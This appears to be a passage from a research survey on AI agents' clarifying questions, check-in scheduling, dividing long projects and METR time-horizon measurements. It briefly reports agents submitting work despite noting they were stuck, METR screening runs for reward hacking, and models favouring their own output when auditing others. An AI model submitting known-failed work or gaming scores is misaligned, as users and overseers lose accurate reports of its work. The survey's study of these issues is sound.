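The program repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, show how an agent can do worse by asking too little. When questions were allowed, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%. Sonnet scored higher without questions, so it was apparently better at inferring the missing information from the code. But its reluctance to ask hurt it most on the outcome-critical repairs, where guessing worked worst. Questions raised GPT-5.2's score on those from 0% to 71%, and Sonnet's only from 45% to 48%.

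Agents respond to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user on MCP-Atlas. When told that the user was present and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and completed 64.9% of the steps the test checks. When told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and completed 56.0%. It also chose fairly well which questions to drop. It asked the waiting user about one question per attempt on outcome-critical tasks, and the busy user about one in every five attempts on benign tasks. Users who tell an agent not to bother them can therefore expect somewhat worse work.

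Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. In a separate check on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of tasks when a detail was deleted from the instructions and 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague phrase. For example, one instruction gave an exact colour code for a spreadsheet's header cells, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess, while an omission is easier to notice. The check used only one model, but the resulting advice is easy to follow. A user who can't say what "good sources" means could write "I haven't decided which sources count".

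### How long an answer stays useful

In the preprint example, an answer lost most of its value once the agent had built the review on a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 84 of the LHAW variants. They turned off the question tool and gave the agent the missing information at a set point in the run, with wording such as "By the way, I should have mentioned".

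They expected the value of an answer to shrink as more work came to depend on the missing information. If $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on it, and those actions can't be undone, then

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

A goal affects almost everything the agent does, so $C$ should rise quickly. An input affects only the steps that use the data. The pass@3 results on MCP-Atlas roughly fit this:

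| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means the first or second action. The goal column is based on 18 pairings of a model with a task and the input column on 28, so differences of a few points mean little. Gulati and colleagues state that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their program repair results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. An agent can often change a program late, especially when tests show what the change broke.

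Agents left to themselves asked their first question about halfway through a session, if they asked at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 office sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its 100 sessions, starting halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three had asked more often on office tasks in the LHAW experiments, perhaps because they were warned there that information might be missing.

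### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can't always ask everything at the start, because some gaps become visible only once it has explored its environment. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks built around such gaps. Each task has three to five gaps, such as missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. One database request, for example, is for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how short a quick stop is. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could read only the request.

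Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by precision, the share that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about. They combine the two in a measure called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

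In April 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The GPT models usually failed to detect that information was missing, and they went ahead on wrong assumptions. Opus sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. Opus 4.6 has 38.3 and GPT-5.4 has 9.7. The scores appear to be pass@3 percentages. Some of the improvement may come from training on the 200 public tasks or on similar ones. Even so, the finding that leading agents nearly always fail when they have to ask no longer holds for tasks of this kind.

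The harness and its instructions also affect how often an agent asks. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the tasks in commercial coding agents, whose standard settings sometimes discourage questions once the agent has begun writing code. They then added a question tool and written guidance on when to ask. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 53% when told it must ask or fail the task. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15%. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, its usual reason for not asking. That rule would be a bad idea in ordinary use, because existing code often contains the answer.

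### Training agents to ask

Models learn mainly from examples that call for an answer. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), this teaches them little about when they need to ask a question or how to phrase it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early study, removed details from software repair tasks and found that interaction with a user improved performance by up to 74% over working without it. This gain made it worth training agents to ask good questions, which written instructions alone may not produce. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct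 answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous.

Trinh and colleagues used a similar method for longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks at a time. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Training improved both its questions and its success rate on 30 tasks it had not seen. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa, so the models had learned something more general than a list of gaps typical of one domain.

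This reward penalizes every bad question by the same amount, regardless of how busy the user is or how much work depends on the answer. It teaches an agent to notice gaps, a skill the April models lacked, but not to judge whether a particular question is worth the interruption.

An agent can ask better questions without asking more of them. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of is usually pointless, but it matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model to ask about images before generating them. They hid details from a full description of each image and rewarded the model for the share it recovered from a simulated user, who sometimes ran out of patience. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model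 helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The skill carried over from simulated users to real ones, but making an image is a much shorter job than a literature review, and these users had a reference image, so they knew what they were aiming for.

### When the user doesn't have the answer

The main weakness of LHAW and HiL-Bench is that their simulated user has every answer and gives it whenever the agent asks the right question. Real people are less reliable. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 people helped agents with planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. In the rule for asking, $R$ is therefore larger with real people, so each question is worth less than the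 tests suggest.

Zhou also tested whether four leading models look for the facts that matter. Each task was missing some facts that would change the best plan and some, similarly worded, that would not. The models uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the others, so they were only slightly better at finding the useful ones, even though much of the value of asking depends on telling the two apart.

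Simulated users also talk differently from people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you", about twice the share for human users. The simulated users asked about twice as many questions, too. An agent trained on such users might learn to expect more help than real users will give it.

More realistic simulated users are becoming available. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to be awkward in 13 ways, including hiding the criteria they will judge the result by, gradually changing their demands and not cooperating with questions. *UserBench*, a 2025 test that Pu and colleagues describe, simulates users who start with an incomplete request and reveal their preferences over several exchanges.

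An undetermined goal is harder to simulate, because the rule for asking assumes that the user wants something in particular that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent asks whether the whole literature review should be about catching bad work. If the user replies "I don't know", the agent's chance of guessing wrong hasn't changed, so $R$ equals $pL$ and the agent has learned only that the matter is open. A firm answer that the user made up on the spot could be worse, because the agent would treat the matter as settled.

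*AcCoRD* (2026), a test with simulated shoppers and travellers, comes closest to this situation. Some of its users accept a second choice only after hearing that the first is unavailable, and some mention a preference only when the agent brings up the relevant feature. The users' scripts contain every preference from the start, so an agent can always learn one by asking about the right feature. To the agent, though, these users look like customers who discover what they want when they see it.

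## Why the three features are harder together

People can usually handle a long job, a large specification or an unsettled goal on its own. They test the result of a long job against something already known. They improve a large specification by trying it out and correcting the results. If they don't know what they want, they look at a few results and choose. When all three features occur together, each one interferes with the usual remedy for another.

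When a task has only two of the three features, one remedy usually still works. Automatic tests can replace most of the supervision in the payroll migration because its goal is settled. Someone who wants a wedding speech based on ten pages of notes may not know what form it should take, but a draft takes a minute, so they can reject several. Someone who sends an agent through public archives for a story about their street may wait hours for something they can't describe in advance, but they have stated so few requirements that almost any good find will do.

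The literature review has none of these advantages. Nobody can write a test for its themes, and each attempt takes hours. The user could still look at results and choose, but only if they know which choices are open. A long specification hides those choices, because an instruction like "Exclude preprints" looks the same whether it is a firm policy or a guess. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues said people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want at the start. Another felt intimidated by the "finality" of her own list of instructions.

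### Forty decisions

A small model shows how the features combine. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any experiment.

Suppose a task involves 40 decisions. The user has stated 30 of them, and the agent gets each of these right 99% of the time. Eight are unstated but guessable, such as whether to work out themes before writing an outline, and the agent gets each right 90% of the time. The last two are undetermined, such as whether the whole review should be about catching bad work. A choice of this kind is right if the user would keep it after seeing the alternative, and the agent has a 50% chance. As with the steps of a run ($p^n$), the chance that all 40 decisions are right is the product:

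$$0.99^{30} \times 0.90^{8} \times 0.50^{2} \approx 0.08$$

The user can state the eight guessable requirements, settle the two open choices by looking at a draft, or do both. Assume that this raises the agent's chance on each of those decisions to 99%:

| What the user does | All 40 right | At most one wrong | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 8% | 33% | 2.1 |
| States the eight | 17% | 58% | 1.4 |
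| Settles the two with a draft | 31% | 69% | 1.1 |
| Does both | 67% | 94% | 0.4 |

If every decision has to be right, each remedy helps more once the other is in place. Stating the eight requirements raises the chance of success by 9 percentage points while the two choices are open, and by 36 points once the user has settled them. A user who works hard on the specification but hasn't decided what they want will therefore gain little from it.

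Stating a requirement may also make the agent less likely to meet the others, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. If adding eight instructions lowered the agent's accuracy on every stated decision from 99% to 98%, its chance of success would rise only from 8% to 12%.

Multiplying the percentages is valid even if the decisions aren't independent, provided that each percentage is the chance of getting a decision right when all the earlier ones were right. But if the percentages are averages over many tasks, shared causes matter. Suppose all eight guesses depend on who will read the review, and the agent identifies the readers correctly 90% of the time. Then the guesses are either all right or all wrong, the chance of success starts at 17%, and a single sentence about the readers would replace eight instructions.

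The requirement that every decision be right matters more. Most literature reviews are still useful despite a wrong choice about headings. If the user can accept one wrong decision, stating the eight adds 25 points, settling the two adds 36, and doing both adds 61, the sum of the separate gains. The effects on the average number of wrong decisions also add. So in this model, the remedies strengthen each other only when a single wrong decision can spoil the result. Some decisions in a review can do that, including the choice of themes and the rule for which papers to include, because everything written later depends on them.

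### How often to check in

The model leaves out time. If the agent finished the task in a minute, an 8% chance of getting everything right would hardly matter, because the user could point out the mistakes, about two of them, and have a good version after a few rounds. With a four-hour run, three rounds take 12 hours. Check-ins during the run catch mistakes sooner, but each one takes up the user's time.

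Let $r$ be the number of wrong turns per hour of the agent's work, $c$ the cost of a check-in in hours, and $t$ the time between check-ins. A wrong turn here is a decision the user would reject and on which later work builds. Check-ins cost $c/t$ per hour. A wrong turn can come at any point between two check-ins, so on average the agent builds on it for half an interval before the user can correct it, which costs $rt/2$ per hour. The total loss per hour is about

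$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{rt}{2}$$

Frequent check-ins make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The sum is lowest where its derivative, $-c/t^2 + r/2$, is zero:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

At that interval the two terms are equal, and together they come to $\sqrt{2rc}$.

Suppose the 2.1 wrong decisions in the model are spread over a run of 42 hours, so that $r$ is 0.05, or one wrong decision every 20 hours. If a check-in takes half an hour, the best interval between check-ins is about 4.5 hours, and the loss is about 13 minutes an hour. If the user first states the eight requirements and settles the two choices, $r$ falls to about 0.01. The best interval is then about 10 hours, and the loss is 6 minutes an hour.

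This calculation counts an hour of the agent's work as equal to an hour of the user's. If an agent hour counts a quarter as much, a half-hour check-in equals two agent hours, so $c$ is 2 and the best interval is about 8.9 hours.

The rule comes from computing, where operators use it to decide how often to save a long job in case the machine fails. John Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), derived it for jobs that restart from the last saved point, or checkpoint. His example was an IBM 360/50 that failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

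The term $c$ includes only the time that a save or check-in takes away from other work. In large computer systems, saving takes several minutes but runs mostly in the background, so it typically holds up the job for only seconds, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). Similarly, an agent that keeps working while the user reads its report adds no waiting time to $c$.

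### Where the rule stops working

The formula works only when $rt$, the expected number of wrong turns per interval, is well below 1, because it counts a separate loss for every wrong turn, even if an earlier one has already made the work useless. With one wrong turn an hour and check-ins that take half an hour each, it gives an interval of one hour and a loss of 60 minutes in every hour, which would mean the agent gets nothing done.

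In the examples above, $rt$ is 0.22 for the 4.5-hour interval and 0.45 for the 8.9-hour one. An exact calculation, which counts only the work before the first wrong turn in each interval as useful, gives 4.3 and 8.3 hours. The approximation is good enough for both, though the longer interval is close to the limit. Daly later refined Young's rule, and according to *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016), the refinement works very well as long as the interval and the save together take less than half the average time between failures. For the longer interval, they take 10.9 of 20 hours, slightly more than half.

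Young also assumed that failures come at random and that somebody notices each one immediately. He admitted that real failures tend to cluster, because people often think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average loss is half an interval for any distribution of failures, so the timing of failures within an interval matters little. It matters more if some runs have a much higher $r$ than others.

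*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in coding agents. An agent using GPT-5-mini attempted 300 program repairs alone and solved 145. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, inspect its work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and add advice. On the repairs the agent had failed alone, it succeeded 23.9% of the time with an inspection every 3 steps and 14.2% with one every 15. On those it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and inspecting every 15 steps used a third fewer tokens than inspecting every 3. Nobody knows beforehand which repairs the agent can do alone, so the researchers' system starts with a short interval, lengthens it after each inspection that finds nothing serious, and shortens it again when an inspection finds trouble.

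A wrong decision is also harder to notice than a crash. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested a monitor that intervenes when an agent's actions match a fixed pattern of trouble. It never intervened in 35 of 152 failed repairs. In those runs, the agent had changed the wrong part of the program, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, and these errors don't make its actions look unusual.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's rule still roughly holds for errors that are detected late, if the delay is much shorter than the time between errors. In that case, the delay adds the same amount to each loss whatever the interval. But a wrong turn that the user misses at one check-in stays in the work until at least the next check-in, so the delay grows with the interval. If the user has a 50% chance of spotting a wrong turn at each check-in,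 the average loss per wrong turn rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals. The best interval then falls from 4.5 hours to 2.6, and the loss per hour rises from 13 minutes to 23.

Users are especially likely to miss an agent's mistake when they haven't decided what would count as one. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. In 5 of the 40 trials, the person failed to identify a mistake. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as a mistake, since an agent might, for example, choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

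The researchers then built a more detailed model of when to check, which also counts the time users spend retracing the steps to find the mistake. They tested it with 48 people working with simulated agents that made planted errors. People finished 13.5% sooner with the model's check-ins than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The model assumes a clear difference between correct and incorrect results, so it doesn't cover a user who is still working out what they want.

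All three features therefore affect the time spent on check-ins. A longer run needs more of them. A larger specification probably raises $c$, because the user has to check the work against more requirements. Unsettled goals raise $r$, because the agent makes more choices that the user may reject. If both $c$ and $r$ double, the best interval is still 4.5 hours, but the loss doubles to about 27 minutes per hour, and no other schedule would reduce it.

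### Splitting a long project into short ones

One reply is that length isn't a real obstacle, because people can divide a long project into short tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide, because each action depends on everything that came before. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though the parts keep affecting one another. A month's work often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and people should nearly always divide projects that take years. Cotra compares many large software projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

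If most projects can be divided into smaller tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would carry out the pieces, with records good enough that no agent needed to know the whole project. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take, since measuring it by one person's working time makes divisible projects look harder than they are.

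Some large projects already fit this description. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. This took nearly 2,000 sessions, an average of about 50 lines of the final program per session.

In a comment on Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), one reader proposed telling which projects divide well by asking how small $T$ can be if an unlimited supply of people may each work on the project for only $T$ hours. For rewriting an existing program that comes with tests, a few days may be enough, because each newcomer can pick a failing test, look up how the original program behaves, and fix that one thing. But the commenter expected these people to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests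 didn't cover.

Some parts of the literature review are easier to divide than others. A newcomer could check ten citations in an hour, but choosing the themes requires having read across the whole collection, so $T$ for that part is most of the reading time. Themes are also the obvious way to divide the writing, so somebody has to do much of the work before they can divide the writing.

Cotra herself thinks the extreme version of the argument probably won't fully work, because projects benefit a lot when everyone involved has a sense of the bigger picture that written assignments don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people without this sense could carry out might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

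*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by the founder of the software company Scalyr, is more sceptical. It argues that finishing part of a project slightly improves a person's understanding of the whole, and that twenty small lessons of this kind can add up to a new approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, those lessons are lost. Scalyr spent ten years building a system for analysing computer logs. Midway through, its largest customer left, and after months of discussion the team decided that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply. This had been a minor detail of the original idea, so no division of the work made at the start could have included it as a goal.

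Written notes can preserve some of these lessons. In a reply to the comment about $T$, the Redwood Research post's author pointed out that AIs are already extremely good, compared with people, at picking up a complicated project from clear notes. But an agent writing about payment schemes may leave a remark about catching bad work out of its notes because it doesn't recognise that the remark is important.

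Dividing the work among agents helps when someone can check each piece and send back the bad ones. Without those checks, if four agents each take ten of the 40 decisions, the chance that all are right is still 8%. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a case where division worked, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded with a shared map of about 30,000 smaller theorems, which showed how the theorems depended on one another and which to attempt next.

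According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents divided the project themselves, and people supplied only a one-line statement of the goal and occasional priorities. The agents could also correct the division as they went. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a theorem marked as a few days' work depended on one marked as months of work. The agents could make such corrections because a mathematical statement is true or false regardless of what anyone prefers. For the literature review, the user has to approve the division because the choice of themes determines what the review is about.

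### Trying many versions

Another reply is that wrong turns don't matter much if agents are cheap to run, because the user can ask for many versions and keep the best. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues said that a human team has to cut four projects down to one, while AI can do all ten "and then you can look at the outcomes".

The check-in formula partly supports this idea. If an agent hour counts only a hundredth as much as a user's hour, a half-hour check-in counts as much as 50 agent hours, and the formula gives an interval longer than the whole 42-hour run. That interval is far outside the range where the formula is accurate, but check-ins should still become rarer as the agent's time matters less. When it matters very little, the user should let the agent finish and start again if the result is bad.

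Making several versions also works well in the 40-decision model. If each version has an independent 8% chance of being entirely right, ten versions give a 56% chance that at least one is, and 28 give 90%. This approach is particularly useful for undetermined choices, because four versions can cover every combination of two yes-or-no choices, and the user finds out what they prefer by looking at them.

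But versions from the same model and the same specification are not independent. If the agent takes "recent papers" to mean the past five years, it will probably do so every time. Suppose it makes the same eight guesses in every version. The chance that all eight are right is 43%, so the chance that at least one version succeeds can't exceed 43%, however many versions there are. With ten versions it is 37%, compared with 56% if the versions were independent. Stating the eight requirements removes this limit. Telling the agents to guess differently from one another would also remove it, if they knew where they were guessing.

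Somebody also has to find the good version. If a program can test the results, the user spends no time on this and never sees the 27 failures. But if the results need judgment, the user has to compare them, and reading 28 reviews at 20 minutes each takes more than nine hours. The user could reject some after a page, but a review that leaves out an important group of papers may read as smoothly as one that includes them. The version that looks best is also likely to do so partly by luck, and the user may want the themes of one version with the sources of another, which means asking for another version.

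Comparing outlines is much quicker. Four one-page outlines take a few minutes to read and may be enough to settle the two open choices. They reveal less about the eight guesses, because a decision such as how to treat conflicting studies often shows only in the finished text.

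## Results on well-specified and open-ended tasks

By late 2026, agents could complete well-specified tasks that would take a person a working week, but they did worse than people on much shorter tasks that need judgment. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of performance on well-specified tasks. The evidence on tasks that need judgment comes from smaller tests and from companies' data on their own use of agents.

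### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

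An agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for reward hacking and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's early results, $\beta$ is about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

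GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and contractors who have never seen the project. A two-hour task therefore takes a new hire two hours, while an employee who knows the code might finish it much sooner. METR also leaves out most of the confusion of ordinary work. When it enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. A test needs these fixes, but users often give agents confusing descriptions.

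### Ten times longer each year

Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on the period and on the tasks:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

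The second and third rows cover the same years and mostly the same models, so the difference between them comes largely from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

By 2026 agents were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

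In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a working week" is usually someone's judgement of how long a task would take, not a measured time.

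### How firm the horizons are

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. With an enlarged task set, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to roughly 3 to 12 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that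 multiplies all the times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

Another problem is that METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

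Some of the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour) was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. Later progress is no less impressive, because models released since have had to improve in the range where longer tasks really are harder, and their horizons have kept doubling.

### Tasks that need judgment

Longer tasks with automatic scoring don't measure how well agents do when nobody can write the scoring rule. In June, METR (2026) saw hints of a difference between the two kinds of task when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Among 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, though it occasionally misread a subtle instruction. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to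 put first.

One of the new tasks in November asked models to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR, as quoted by Faisal, rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both accounts could be right if a design can pass METR's bar without being one that a researcher would want to run.

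In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included a test of this kind, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. LMCA has a model score more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and compares its scores with those of experts.

Scoring one argument is a short task with a short instruction, so the length of the run can't explain why the models fall behind. LMCA treats the experts' scores as the right answers, so a program can grade the models' judgment, whereas someone at METR had to read each evaluation design and decide whether it was good.

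There are only a few judgment tasks, and METR warns that this makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. These tasks are slow to build and grade, so they will probably stay scarce for longer than coding tasks.

### Two long proofs with an exact test

Agents' clearest successes on long tasks come from mathematics. In a computer-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that it follows from earlier steps. Agents can therefore find out immediately whether a step works and build on it with little risk that it contains a subtle error.

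In one example, Anthropic's agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with little human direction. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) adds that a single researcher was in charge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that newer models wrote a proof in 30 hours. The two times aren't a clean measure of progress, since a complete formal proof was already public when the newer models wrote theirs.

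*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, describes a larger project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. This is the theorem that every finite simple group, a building block of finite symmetry, appears on a known list. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The company's staff directed the agents, so the project is weaker evidence about unsupervised work than the Fermat proof, where people intervened only occasionally.

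The two projects also differ in how much people had to specify. Fermat's theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A formal statement of the classification has to define every group on the list. The checking program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. If a definition is wrong, the agents may correctly prove a different theorem. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions, which is still far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

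Both jobs were very long, and the second also had a large specification. In each, the goal was completely settled and human mathematicians had already worked out how to reach it. Agents don't always need a known method, since Anthropic's announcement also lists two open problems in black hole physics that the new models solved. But they do seem to benefit greatly from knowing what would count as success.

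### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried agents on work without such a test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests into one scale. The 17-point gap on real work suggests that the usual tests don't measure something that matters to an employer.

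On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. All three weaknesses would hurt the literature review. For example, an agent that settles for its first attempt will keep whatever themes its first search suggested.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for any harness that uses one model to audit another, because an auditor that shares the preferences of the model it audits is likely to approve choices that a person would reject.

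Epoch set a high bar. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. METR also has roughly a contractor in mind when it measures the length of a task. Its results may therefore differ from Epoch's partly because METR compares models with a capable outsider, while Epoch compares them with an employee who knows what colleagues will find interesting.

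### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their agents do work assigned by their own staff. OpenAI found that its models do less well on this work than on the tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses both companies' data to argue that time horizons like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Faisal reports that, in Naam's analysis, the real-work horizons at an 80% success rate are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

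For the METR side of the comparison, Naam used horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. The estimates are based on how ECI scores relate to METR horizons in models that have both. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which puts them between about six and nine hours. That range is plausible, because a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours if the usual ratio of five still holds.

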